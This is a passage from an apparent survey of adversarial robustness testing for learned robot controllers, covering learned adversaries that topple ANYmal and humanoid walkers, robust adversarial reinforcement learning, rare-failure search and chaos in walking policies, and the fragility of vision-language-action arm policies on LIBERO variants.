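Each value can change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so going from one extreme to the other takes 0.4 seconds. The 3° limit is based on a comparison with a motion-capture system, which showed that the robot's estimate of its orientation was wrong by almost 3° at worst while it walked on a flat floor indoors. Such errors tend to grow on rough or slippery ground. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), an ANYmal weighed 55 kg with its equipment, so a force of 15 N is less than 3% of its weight.

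Within these limits, no adversary using a single channel made the robot fall, but adversaries using any two channels or all three did.

This could mean that the channels interact, for example if an awkward turn puts the legs where a false tilt reading does most harm. Their effects could also simply add up. If bad commands and false readings can each take the robot at most 60% of the way to a fall, neither is enough alone, but both together are. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. The single-channel searches also don't rule out a fall, and a better adversary might cause one through a single channel. Either way, Shi and colleagues' advice to test channels together is sound, because separate tests of commands, sensor errors and slips would have missed this controller's failures.

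The adversary can also use the terrain. On flat ground, it attacks at once and brings the robot down in little more than a second. Near stairs, it spends about five seconds turning the robot toward the edge, then uses the stairs to make it fall. The adversary learned this plan rather than being programmed with it, because its reward favours falls and it receives the same terrain measurements as the controller.

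### The test on a real robot

Simulated robots sometimes fall because of how the simulator works. To rule this out, Shi and colleagues attacked a physical ANYmal on flat ground. They used only false orientation readings and bad commands, which they could feed into the robot's software exactly as in simulation. They left out pushes because carefully chosen forces can be applied to each foot only in a simulator.

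With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, and its joint movements were similar in both. To protect the hardware, an automatic stop ended the real test before the robot hit the ground. With the errors scaled down to 2°, the robot kept its balance in both settings.

These errors are small. For a body half a metre above the ground, a tilt error of 3° is equivalent to misplacing its weight by 2.6 cm, and a 2° error is equivalent to 1.7 cm. A four-legged robot's feet are much farther apart than that, so a steady error of this size should be harmless. The attack must work by varying the error as the robot steps, while the commands keep it off balance.

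The result at 2° does not establish a safe limit. Shi and colleagues shrank an attack that the adversary had learned with a 3° limit, and they do not report training a new one for 2°. An attack designed for the smaller limit might use different timing and succeed.

Shi and colleagues consider the risk of such failures in use to be non-negligible, since errors of nearly 3° do occur. But with this controller the robot walked for 78 minutes on the mountain without falling, on ground where orientation estimates get worse, which suggests that the errors rarely occur in a harmful order. A fall like the one in the laboratory requires the errors and the commands to go wrong together, in the right sequence. An intruder in the robot's software could produce that sequence, but it would take a long time to occur by chance.

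### A controller that plans

Neural networks are known for failing on slightly altered inputs, so they were an obvious possible cause of the falls. Shi and colleagues therefore attacked a different kind of controller, an open-source model predictive controller for the Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot. This controller uses a physical model of the robot to plan its next movements, carries out the beginning of the plan and then plans again, rather than learning by trial and error.

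In simulation, an adversary with the same limits and reward toppled this robot too by controlling its commands and orientation readings. When the planner receives a false tilt reading, it makes a plan that suits a position the robot isn't in. This shows that the problem isn't confined to neural networks. But it is one demonstration on a different machine, without a success rate, so it doesn't show which kind of controller is harder to topple.

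### Fine-tuning the stronger controller

Shi and colleagues then tried to repair the stronger controller. They trained an adversary with all three channels and resumed the controller's training with the same reward. Each simulated robot had a 5% chance of facing the adversary instead of random disturbances. They kept the share low because robots fall constantly and learn to move timidly if they face the adversary too often.

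The repair barely affected ordinary walking. On flat ground, rough ground, stairs and random stones, the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s, and average joint torque changed by less than 2 newton-metres. By contrast, retraining the simulated runner had made it lose more often to a normal blocker.

The fine-tuned controller also did better in conditions that the adversary hadn't trained it for. On a wet whiteboard and on a soft mattress, the original controller quickly lost its balance when disturbed, while the fine-tuned one reacted and stayed up. These demonstrations come without counts of successes and failures, but they are some evidence that the gains carry over to unfamiliar conditions.

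Shi and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the fine-tuned controller, but it couldn't topple the robot, even when they raised the limit on orientation errors from 3° to 5°. The physical robot also stayed upright when an operator added further disturbances during the attack. In the earlier cases, new attacks nearly always beat the defence, as they did with the runner and all three defended versions of KataGo.

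### What one failed re-attack proves

The failed re-attack shows only that one kind of search found no attack under these limits. Some of KataGo's retrained versions also looked safe until a later adversary beat them. Attacks on sensor readings have also improved. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) reports that a learned adversary was much stronger than earlier methods. A controller that passed the older tests might well have failed the new one.

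Researchers have long made this mistake with image classifiers. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) introduced a check for it in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. They alter the last stage of a defended classifier so that a successful attack certainly exists, then run the defenders' own attack against the altered classifier. If the attack misses this known weakness, its failure against the real defence is not evidence that the defence works. The evaluations of eleven out of thirteen published defences failed this check, and stronger attacks broke those defences.

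Shi and colleagues' method does better than that by a rough version of the same standard. It found the sideways weakness they had planted in the blind controller. Before the stronger controller was fine-tuned, the method also toppled it, with a smaller orientation error than the 5° later allowed. These successes show that the search can find attacks on a controller of this design, which makes its failure after fine-tuning more meaningful. The fine-tuned controller is probably harder to topple within these limits than the original.

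The fine-tuned controller may still have weaknesses that the adversary can no longer find. The adversary learns by treating lurches and strained motors as signs that the robot is closer to falling. A controller that has learned to suppress small lurches produces fewer of these signs, even if a longer sequence of pushes and sensor errors would still topple it. Researchers could test for this, as in Zimmermann's check, by planting a new weakness in the fine-tuned controller and seeing whether the adversary finds it.

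Each run also tends to settle on a single strategy. By changing the weights of the hints, Shi and colleagues got their adversaries to cause other failures, such as the body striking a front leg or a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park search directly for a variety of failures in *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025). Their program shapes a simulated patch of ground with 64 numbers and keeps the hardest terrain it finds for each mixture of faults, such as stumbling, hitting the ground too hard or drifting off course. It tests each terrain 20 times from slightly different starting positions and favours those on which the robot fails consistently.

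For the two-legged robot Cassie, eight hours of searching produced 930 terrains, and the robot's pelvis hit the ground at least once on 598 of them. One terrain showed that Cassie veers to one side on narrow platforms of a particular width, which a hand-built test course could easily have missed. The case for the fine-tuned ANYmal's robustness would be much stronger if hundreds of searches as varied as these all failed against it.

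Even then, the searches would cover only the channels they attacked. Shi and colleagues did not attack the 208 height measurements because their method might struggle to control so many values at once, and they name this as a limitation. The stronger controller uses those measurements to place the robot's feet. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that the robot may step off a narrow cliff when the edge hides the drop from the sensors, because the controller treats the ground as continuous.

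A guarantee would need a mathematical proof instead of a search. *ContractionPPO* (2026) tries to build such a guarantee into a controller's training. It describes certified walking as still a challenge and notes that most learned walking controllers have no formal guarantee of stability.

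## Walking robots trained against a learned pusher

ANYmal's stronger controller could already walk well before Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it against an adversary. An older method introduces the adversary from the start, so the robot must learn to walk while another agent learns to push it over.

The method comes from *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017). Pinto and colleagues wanted controllers that would still work where the simulator was wrong. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the difference acts on a robot's foot like an extra force against its motion. They reasoned that a robot able to withstand well-chosen forces should also cope with unexpected friction or weight.

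Write $\pi$ for the robot's policy and $\alpha$ for the adversary's. Both depend on the same reward $r$, which the robot tries to raise and the adversary tries to lower:

$$\max_\pi \min_\alpha\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r\big(s_t, a_{\pi,t}, a_{\alpha,t}\big)\right],$$

where $a_{\pi,t}$ is the robot's action at step $t$ and $a_{\alpha,t}$ is the adversary's push, which can't exceed a fixed force. The two train in turns. The robot learns for a number of rounds while the adversary stays frozen, then the adversary learns while the robot stays frozen, and so on. Each turn is the one-player problem described earlier. If the adversary never changed, the robot could learn to resist only that adversary's habits.

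Pinto and colleagues tried this on five simulated bodies, including a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, whose feet the adversary could push. The adversaries learned sensible tactics. When a pole was balanced on a fast-moving cart, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction the cart was already going, so the cart had to speed up even more to stay under it. A push the other way would have been easier to handle, because the cart could have slowed down.

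An adversary with this kind of zero-sum reward never made ANYmal fall. The design probably worked better against the hoppers because the best ones earned around 3,600 points in a run, so ending a run early greatly reduced their reward.

For each task, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers with different random starting points. In tests without pushes, those trained with an adversary had higher average rewards in all four of the harder tasks. The best controllers differed less. Training with an adversary raised the best walker's reward from 5,418 to 5,854, but the best hopper's fell slightly, from 3,614 to 3,590. Part of the average gain must therefore have come from fewer bad training runs. The controllers trained with an adversary also kept more of their reward when the team changed the body's mass or the floor's friction.

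The team then froze the finished controllers and trained a new adversary against them. The controllers trained with an adversary again did better than those trained without one. This re-attack came two years before Gleave and colleagues' work on simulated humanoids, and the defence held up to some extent. But the new adversary was similar to those the controllers had practised against, and the team reported rewards rather than falls, so the results don't show how hard a push each controller could take.

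### When the pusher is too strong

The limit on the adversary's force determines how hard the training is. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. A higher limit makes the robot practise in worse situations, but Pinto and colleagues found that very large forces make learning unstable. If the limit is high enough, the adversary can always stop the robot from doing its task.

If the adversary can knock the robot down within half a second whatever the robot does, every action earns about the same poor reward, and the robot can't learn which actions are better. It also gets almost no practice at steady walking. Wang and colleagues avoided the same problem by starting their adversary against weak versions of KataGo.

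*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* points out that learning to upset a hard-to-stabilise system is easier than learning to control it. The adversary can therefore get ahead early and stay ahead. This seems to have happened in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where controllers trained by Pinto's method drove less safely and less efficiently. Training went better when the adversary also had a cooperative reward and both sides averaged over their past strategies, which made them change more gradually.

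Long, Yu and colleagues (2024) note in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control* that legged robots are commonly trained with random forces of up to 30 newtons. When they raised the limit to 100 newtons, training collapsed. Raising it gradually prevented the collapse, but the finished controller performed worse than one trained against their learned adversary. They suspect that random pushes stop being challenging late in training because many come from directions the robot can easily handle.

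Limiting the adversary's force doesn't solve all of this, because a robot under constant attack may survive by becoming overly cautious. Recent work such as *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still uses the basic two-player design, so the adversary's strength remains a practical problem.

### Charging the adversary for force

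Long and colleagues train a four-legged robot against an adversary that observes the robot's state and chooses a force of up to 100 newtons. To keep the adversary from overwhelming the robot, they make it pay for the force it uses. The idea comes from H-infinity control, a branch of engineering that judges a controller by the most error any disturbance can cause relative to its own size. For a walking robot with policy $\pi$, that measure is

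$$\lVert T(\pi) \rVert_\infty = \sup_{d \neq 0} \frac{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[C(s_t)\big]}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert d(s_t)\rVert_2\big]}.$$

Here $d(s_t)$ is the force that the adversary applies in state $s_t$. The cost $C(s_t)$ is the maximum task reward minus the reward the robot actually receives. For ordinary walking, the cost depends on how well the robot follows speed and turning commands.

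Finding the controller with the smallest possible ratio is too hard. Long and colleagues instead choose a limit $\eta$ and train the robot to satisfy

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[C(s_t) - \eta\,\lVert d(s_t)\rVert_2\big] < 0,$$

which means that its average cost per newton stays below $\eta$. The adversary tries to make the same quantity as large as possible, with later steps counting for less.

For example, suppose $\eta = 0.01$. A 100-newton push that causes a cost of 0.6 is worth $0.6 - 1.0 = -0.4$ to the adversary. A 20-newton push that catches the robot with one foot in the air and causes a cost of 0.5 is worth $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. The smaller push is worth more even though it does slightly less damage, so the adversary learns to push at moments when a little force does a lot of harm. The robot can usually learn something from those pushes.

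After each round of training, $\eta$ moves a tenth of the way toward the latest measured ratio of cost to force, so nobody has to guess the right value. If the robot exceeds the limit, the training puts more weight on getting back under it. Long and colleagues report immediate failure when they left the constraint out.

The method delivers less than its name implies. In classical H-infinity control, the bound holds for every possible disturbance, which guarantees that the system stays stable when disturbances are small enough. Here the robot only has to satisfy the bound on average against the adversary it trains with. A different adversary might find a push that degrades the robot's performance far more per newton.

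Long and colleagues did test for this by freezing each finished controller and training a new adversary against it for 500 rounds. Under these attacks, their controller followed its commands better than the controllers they compared it with. That is good evidence that the training helps against more than one adversary. But they don't report how often the robots fell, so we can't tell whether it takes a harder push to topple the robot after this training.

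They also ran the controller on two real robots, the Unitree Aliengo and A1, which kept their balance on stairs and greasy surfaces while being pushed. An A1 also walked on its hind legs while heavy objects hit it. These demonstrations show that the skill carries over to hardware, but they did not include a search for the worst push.

### Attacking only at weak moments

Another way to limit the adversary is to restrict how often it can act. *Keep on Going* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) does this for the Unitree G1 humanoid with a method called SA2RT, short for selective adversarial attack for robust training. Like Shi and colleagues' fine-tuning, SA2RT starts with a controller that can already walk. It then alternates between training the adversary and training the controller.

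This adversary doesn't push the robot. It adds errors to the robot's sensor readings and its map of the ground, and interferes with its motor commands and joint torques. At each step $t$ it also sets a switch $b_t$ to 1 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't. It may attack at most $N_a$ times in a run, a budget that the training replaces with a fee $\lambda$ for each attack:

$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \big(\rho_t - \lambda\, b_t\big)\Big].$$

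Here $\rho_t$ is the adversary's reward at step $t$ for making the robot fall, tilt, rotate or bounce. The adversary also gets more reward when the controller does badly at its own task.

The penalty for attacking makes the adversary wait. In one test, it leaves the robot alone on flat ground, then makes it fall with a few attacks as it prepares to climb stairs. The adversary also attacks more often on difficult terrain than on flat ground, and more often during a dance than during a simple walk. This agrees with Jiang and colleagues' finding that game-playing agents are close to failure only at a few moments.

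Zhang and colleagues compared this selective adversary with one that attacks at every step. Constant attacks are stronger, but they change the robot's experience so much that it learns to be cautious everywhere. As the permitted disturbances grew, controllers trained under constant attack got worse at undisturbed walking, eventually falling below controllers trained with random disturbances. Selective attacks harmed undisturbed walking less. The penalty for attacking, $\lambda$, needs careful tuning. The controller improved as $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1, then got worse as $\lambda$ rose to 10, because the adversary attacked too rarely for the controller to learn much from it.

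The simulated tests compare three ways of training. The random disturbances and the learned attacks affect the same sensors and motors and stay within the same limits.

| Controller's training | Success under random disturbances | Success under learned attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0% |
| Random disturbances | 94.4% | 0% |
| SA2RT | 97.4% | 95.7% |

The controller in the middle row nearly always succeeds under random disturbances but never succeeds when an adversary chooses them, even though no single disturbance is larger. Its basin must have an edge within the range of errors it trained on, and random sampling rarely finds that edge.

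The 95.7% is harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new adversary against the finished controller. If they reused the adversary from training, they tested the controller only against a known attack. Several defended versions of KataGo passed that kind of test and then lost to a new adversary.

Zhang and colleagues ran 50 trials with a real robot on each of five kinds of terrain. Compared with random disturbances, SA2RT raised the success rate from 54% to 90% on slopes and from 47% to 84% on stairs. On gravel, sand and grass, where the original controller had done better, the gains were 13 to 22 points. The paper reports an overall improvement of 40%, which is a relative figure based on the average success rate rising from about 65% to 90%.

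In another test, the robot copied a 120-second dance. The controller trained with random disturbances lost its balance after 65 seconds, while the SA2RT controller finished with 32% less error in its joint positions. No adversary took part in either real-world test, so the results are evidence that training against a selective attacker helps a robot in ordinary difficult conditions.

### How researchers usually push a humanoid

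Most tests of push recovery use forces that the researchers choose in advance or draw at random, even when the robot was trained with an adversary. *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains* (2025) applies constant forces to a two-legged robot and measures how long it stays upright. Simulating the robot's leg linkages more accurately raised the average time before a fall from 4.77 to 8.48 seconds. Adding an adversary during training raised it to 9.71 seconds, a smaller gain.

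Lee and colleagues' G1 controller survived 91.4% of sideways, forward and backward shoves of 3 m/s. In their method, Adversarial Dynamics Priors (ADP), the adversary is a network that assesses whether the robot's movements look physically right, and it never pushes the robot. The researchers also increased the shove in steps of 0.5 m/s and recorded the largest at which the robot survived at least about 80% of the time, averaged over four directions. Multiplied by the robot's mass, this came to 115.5 newton-seconds, compared with 99 for the best rival controller.

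The gap is 16.5 newton-seconds, one step of the test, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. The rival's figure is also questionable, because the rival survived only 73.4% of shoves in the separate test at 99 newton-seconds. An average over four directions can also hide weakness in one of them. A robot that survives every shove from three directions and only one in five from the fourth would still average 80%.

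*ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well a G1 robot keeps walking while something pulls on it. Its controller receives a running estimate of the outside forces on the robot's body, calculated from the robot's movements and motor commands. The researchers trained the controller with forces of up to 40 newtons and tested it with steady pulls on the torso of up to 60 newtons. It held its speed and direction better than a controller without the estimate, including under forces outside its training range.

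The force estimate lags behind the true force, as Lyu and colleagues acknowledge. With the settings they used on the real robot, it would reach only about 45% of the true force after 0.2 seconds, and a filter then delays it further. ADAPT is therefore well suited to a heavy bag or a steady pull. It would have much more trouble following an adversary like the one that attacked ANYmal, which could change its push fifty times a second, and tests with steady pulls can't reveal this weakness.

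Some tests cover a much wider range of disturbances. *HWC-Loco* (2025) describes random forces of up to 200 newtons on each part of a simulated humanoid, and sudden changes of up to 2 m/s in its velocity. *Predictive Style Matching* (2026) measures how well three controllers recover from pushes of different directions and strengths. The controller that closely tracked reference movements fell in 21.5% of trials, while the other two fell in just over 4%. A robot that tracks a fixed movement has less freedom to respond when a push takes it off course.

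A single fixed push can also expose fragile controllers with little effort, though it is weak evidence about how controllers handle other kinds of pushes. In *ControlHarbor* (2026), a set of tests for controllers designed by coding agents, humanoid walkers designed only for speed fell under a push of 75 newtons. A controller designed for both speed and robustness stayed up and kept moving in more than 94% of trials under each disturbance, including this push.

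Tests of four-legged robots often work the same way. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) reports that adding a learned component to a conventional controller raised its average survival over a fixed grid of disturbances from 50.35% to 77.29%. The improvement is large, and the grid makes the comparison fair, but the figure is still an average.

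### Has the smallest toppling push grown?

For a simple ANYmal controller, the answer is yes, as far as Shi and colleagues' search could tell.

The published tests described here don't establish the smallest push that can topple a humanoid. No search for that push has turned up from 2025 or 2026, though one may exist. The nearest figure is Lee and colleagues' 115.5 newton-seconds, which measures the strength of a shove that the robot usually survives when nobody chooses the worst moment in its stride. The smallest push that could topple the same robot might be far weaker, and Lee and colleagues' figure could rise without that minimum changing.

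SA2RT comes closer to a worst-case test because an adversary chooses when and how to disturb the robot. But the adversary disturbs sensors and motors. The results are also success rates at fixed limits, so they don't give the smallest disturbance that would cause a fall.

The missing measurement looks feasible, because the search that Shi and colleagues ran on ANYmal should also work on a simulated G1, with a new adversary for each controller. *Toward Robust, Contact-aware, and Autonomous Humanoid Loco-manipulation* (2026) notes that conventional walking controllers typically have no explicit measure of how much disturbance they can take, so engineers often assess robustness only after deployment. It proposes using such a measure to plan each step, which would let a robot choose steps that leave it further from a fall.

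## Simulated runners, drivers and robot arms: failures that standard tests miss

A robot can also fall without being pushed, because it started in an awkward pose. If such poses are rare enough, an ordinary test will probably not include one. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for failures of this kind in agents trained by reinforcement learning on two tasks. In one, a simulated humanoid has to stay standing and fails if its head drops below 0.7 m. In the other, the agent drives a simulated racing car and fails if it hits a wall.

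Each test begins from a randomly drawn starting condition, which is one of about 60 million recorded standing poses for the humanoid and a newly generated track for the driver. The tester may choose among these conditions but can't invent new ones or interfere afterwards, so any failure could also have occurred in an ordinary test.

A typical humanoid falls about once in 110,000 episodes, and its entire training took fewer than 300,000 episodes. Even 300,000 random tests would have about a 6.5% chance of producing no falls, since $(1 - 1/110{,}000)^{300{,}000} \approx 0.065$.

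### Learning where weaker agents fail

The adversary that toppled ANYmal could learn from near-falls, but Uesato and colleagues record only whether the agent failed, so nothing guides their search until the first failure. To solve this, they use failures from the agent's training. Earlier versions of the agent failed much more often, and so did versions that added random noise to their actions to explore.

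A neural network learns from these training records to predict the probability $f(x)$ that the agent fails from a start $x$, given the stage of training and the amount of noise. This failure predictor needs no extra episodes. To find a failure, the search draws 10,000 random poses (or 1,000 random tracks) and runs the finished agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk. If the agent survives, the search draws a new batch.

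Uesato and colleagues compared this with random testing and with replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. The table shows the median expected number of episodes before the first failure across five agents, with the range in brackets.

| Search | Driver | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Starts that caused failures in training | Found none | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |
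| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |

For the humanoid, the predictor reduced the expected search time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train it. Drawing ten times as many candidates for each test roughly halved the search time.

Replays showed that one of the five humanoids had learned to survive every start that had toppled it in training. It still fell from other starts, so training had not fixed the underlying weakness.

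The method assumes that the finished agent fails in roughly the same situations as its weaker versions. This assumption worked well for both tasks but won't always hold. One of KataGo's earliest networks resisted a trick that beat the strongest one, so the early network's defeats would have been a poor guide to that weakness. If a fault appears only as an agent improves, the predictor may never learn about it.

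### From a biased search to a failure rate

A search that picks dangerous starts will see far more failures than normal use would produce. To estimate the true rate, Uesato and colleagues give each failure a weight. If $p(x)$ is the normal probability of start $x$ and $q(x)$ is the probability that the tester picks it, the estimate after $n$ tests is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,c_i,$$

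where $c_i$ is 1 if the agent failed in test $i$ and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose one start in 10,000 is hard, and the agent fails from 20% of hard starts and never from the rest. A tester who picks hard starts half the time sees a failure in 10% of tests. Hard starts are 5,000 times as common in these tests as in normal episodes, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is $0.1/5{,}000$, or one failure in 50,000 episodes, which is the true rate.

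Uesato and colleagues make $q(x)$ proportional to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. If two starts are equally common under $p(x)$, one with a predicted risk of 4% is therefore sampled twice as often as one with a risk of 1%. Using $f(x)$ itself would make that four times as often and would sample moderately risky starts too rarely. A rare failure from one of those starts would then get a huge weight and distort the estimate.

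The weights make the estimate correct on average even if the predictor is poor, as long as every start that can cause a failure has some chance of being selected. But if the predictor greatly underrates one kind of failure, a short test will probably miss it, and the estimated failure rate will be too low.

In practice, the weighted method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000. For the driver, the weighted method needed 750 episodes and random testing needed 11,000.

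The team also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of a humanoid saved at different stages of training. After 500,000 random tests, 36 of the versions had never failed, so those results could not be used to rank them. The version chosen with the weighted method was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random tests. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so choosing the last version would have been a mistake.

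### Tiny differences that grow

Some agents behave very differently from two almost identical starting positions. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) tilted the torso of a simulated two-legged walker by up to 0.0005 degrees in either direction, then ran the same trained controller each time. The runs had clearly diverged after about 50 simulation steps, and they earned quite different total rewards. Neither the simulator nor the controller had any randomness, so only the tilt could have caused the difference.

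The Lyapunov exponent $\lambda$ measures how fast two nearly identical runs separate. If their states differ by a very small distance $d_0$ at first, then after $t$ steps they differ by roughly

$$d_t \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda t}.$$

If the initial gap is $d_0 = 0.0001$ and it grows exponentially at rate $\lambda = 0.16$ per step, it reaches 0.0005 after 10 steps, 0.012 after 30 and about 1 after 58. Making the initial gap ten times smaller delays reaching 1 by only 14 steps, so a better sensor gives little extra warning. With $\lambda = -0.16$, the gap instead shrinks to 0.00002 after 10 steps.

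A system has as many exponents as its state has dimensions, which is 18 for the walker. The largest exponent determines how fast nearby runs separate. If it is positive but the exponents sum to a negative number, nearby runs spread apart in some directions while the total volume they occupy shrinks. The runs stay within a limited region but cannot be predicted far ahead, which mathematicians call chaos.

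Young and Pugeault measured the exponents of controllers trained with three standard algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks. On three simple tasks, which involve moving a point to a target or balancing a pole on a cart, SAC and TD3 had negative exponents and Dreamer V3 had slightly positive ones. All three algorithms produced chaos when they controlled the walker or a two-legged running "cheetah". When the same bodies received no commands, the largest exponent was zero, so the controllers caused the sensitivity.

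### Separating without failing

Two runs can separate while both succeed. Dreamer V3's standing walker had the largest exponent of any Dreamer controller, 0.169, and still earned 973 of 1,000 points. Two walkers can be half a stride out of step, with every joint in a different position, and both be walking well. The target set includes any sequence of postures that produces steady walking, so runs can drift apart inside it.

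Young and Pugeault also calculated an exponent for the reward at each step, and it was positive for the walker and the cheetah. This doesn't prove failure either, because if the reward rises and falls with each stride, two runs that are out of step will earn different amounts at any moment but may earn the same overall.

The total rewards are more worrying because some of the SAC walker's runs did far worse than others when Young and Pugeault varied the size of the tiny tilt, even though the average reward was good. They argue that an attacker could pick the tilt that leads to the worst run. That seems plausible, but they did not train such an attacker.

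The exponent describes only vanishingly small differences, so it can't replace a push test. A robot with a negative exponent corrects tiny errors but may still fall under a moderate push, and a chaotic walker may survive a hard one.

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault changed how Dreamer V3 trains. This algorithm learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to imagine what will happen over the next 15 steps. The model is partly random, so repeated predictions from the same state differ. Young and Pugeault draw three predictions and add their spread to the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

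$$L = L_{\text{Dreamer}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\mathrm{Var}(S_t) + \mathrm{Var}(H_t)\big].$$

Here $S_t$ stands for the predicted states at step $t$ and $H_t$ for the contents of the model's memory. The controller now has an incentive to choose actions whose consequences are easy to predict. The table shows five of the seven tasks.

| Task | Reward before | Reward after | Exponent before | Exponent after |
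|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point to target | 870 | 881 | 0.033 | −0.028 |
| Swing up a pole | 781 | 866 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| Walker, standing | 973 | 962 | 0.169 | 0.065 |
| Walker, walking | 949 | 951 | 0.161 | 0.141 |
| Cheetah, running | 738 | 675 | 0.034 | 0.028 |

The exponent fell in six of the seven tasks but became negative in only one. The standing walker benefits substantially, since a gap of 0.0001 now takes about 141 steps, instead of 55, to grow to 1. For walking, the same growth takes 66 steps instead of 57, which hardly matters in a run of 1,000.

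The added term also helped when Young and Pugeault added random noise to every observation. The new controllers scored higher than the originals in four of six tasks and about the same in the other two. This is decent evidence that they resist ordinary sensor noise better, but not that they better resist errors an adversary chooses.

### Robot arms in altered scenes

Standard tests miss the humanoid's falls because such falls are rare. Robot arms fail very often outside their standard test, but the test misses these failures because its scenes are nearly identical to the training scenes.

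LIBERO is a simulated benchmark of household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket, with 50 human demonstrations of each task. The standard test repeats the training tasks with the objects moved by barely visible amounts. Researchers mostly use it to test vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Many of these models succeed more than 90% of the time.

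In 2025, two groups retested these policies in altered scenes. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change, including moving the camera, changing the arm's starting pose, and moving objects or placing unfamiliar ones beside them. The table shows success rates for four of the ten policies they tested.

| Policy | Standard test | Camera changed | Starting pose changed | Objects moved or added |
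|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 76.5% |

RIPT-VLA is the only one of the ten models trained with reinforcement learning. It is OpenVLA-OFT trained further by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task. The other nine learned only by imitating demonstrations. RIPT-VLA's scores are almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's in every column, so the extra training did not cause the weakness or fix it. These failures are therefore mostly evidence about imitation learning, and are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning than the humanoid's falls.

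Only some of the changes are modest, although Fei and colleagues call them all that. The camera could move up to 75 degrees around the scene or to twice its normal distance, and many people would also struggle to guide an arm after such a change. The starting joint angles changed by 0.1 to 0.5 in total, presumably in radians, or about 6 to 29 degrees. A person reaching for a can would hardly notice that difference, so the resulting drop from 94% to 7% for $\pi_0$ is much more damning than a failure after a large camera move.

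OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 57% of trials with a changed camera, 39% with a changed starting pose and 19% with both. Multiplying the first two rates gives 22%, so the combined result is mostly what two independent problems would produce, with a small extra drop.

Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations in varied scenes. Success with a changed camera rose from 56% to 93%. But as with ANYmal's one-sided retraining, the gain was limited for a change that the training had not covered. Success with a changed starting pose, which the new demonstrations had not varied, rose only from 22% to 30%.

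### Do the arms repeat memorised motions?

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved objects further, often by swapping two of them. OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ then failed every time in all four groups of tasks. A newer policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, succeeded in 38% of trials in one group and 8% to 20% in the others.

Zhou and colleagues blame rote memorisation of movements and layouts. In their examples, an arm told to pick up a bottle of salad dressing reaches for the bottle's usual spot even after the bottle has been removed, and grasps a can of soup if one is there instead. It makes nearly the same movement when the instruction is a string of random letters. They give no counts for these examples.

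The policies clearly use what they see and don't just replay fixed motions. A replayed motion would work equally well wherever the camera stood, because moving the camera moves nothing on the table, yet OpenVLA's success falls from 76.5% to 1.1% when the camera moves. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, success dropped almost to zero.

Singh and Kanjilal (2026) provide another reason for doubt in *RageVLA*. They had $\pi_{0.5}$ pick up an object that they had moved along one of two directions. It succeeded in over 90% of trials when the object was moved 7 cm, about 60% at 14 cm and about 10% at 28 cm. A fixed motion that ended 7 cm from a can would usually miss it, so $\pi_{0.5}$ must be adjusting its movement to some extent.

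In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies on tasks in which the requested object had swapped places with another, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five policies almost always closed the gripper where the object had stood in training. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

The team next kept the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it. Three policies, including OpenVLA-OFT, went to the place that mattered in the scene's original task. The other three ($\pi_0$, a variant of it and, usually, $\pi_{0.5}$) went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes. The policies have therefore mainly memorised a destination, which some associate with the scene and others with the object's name.

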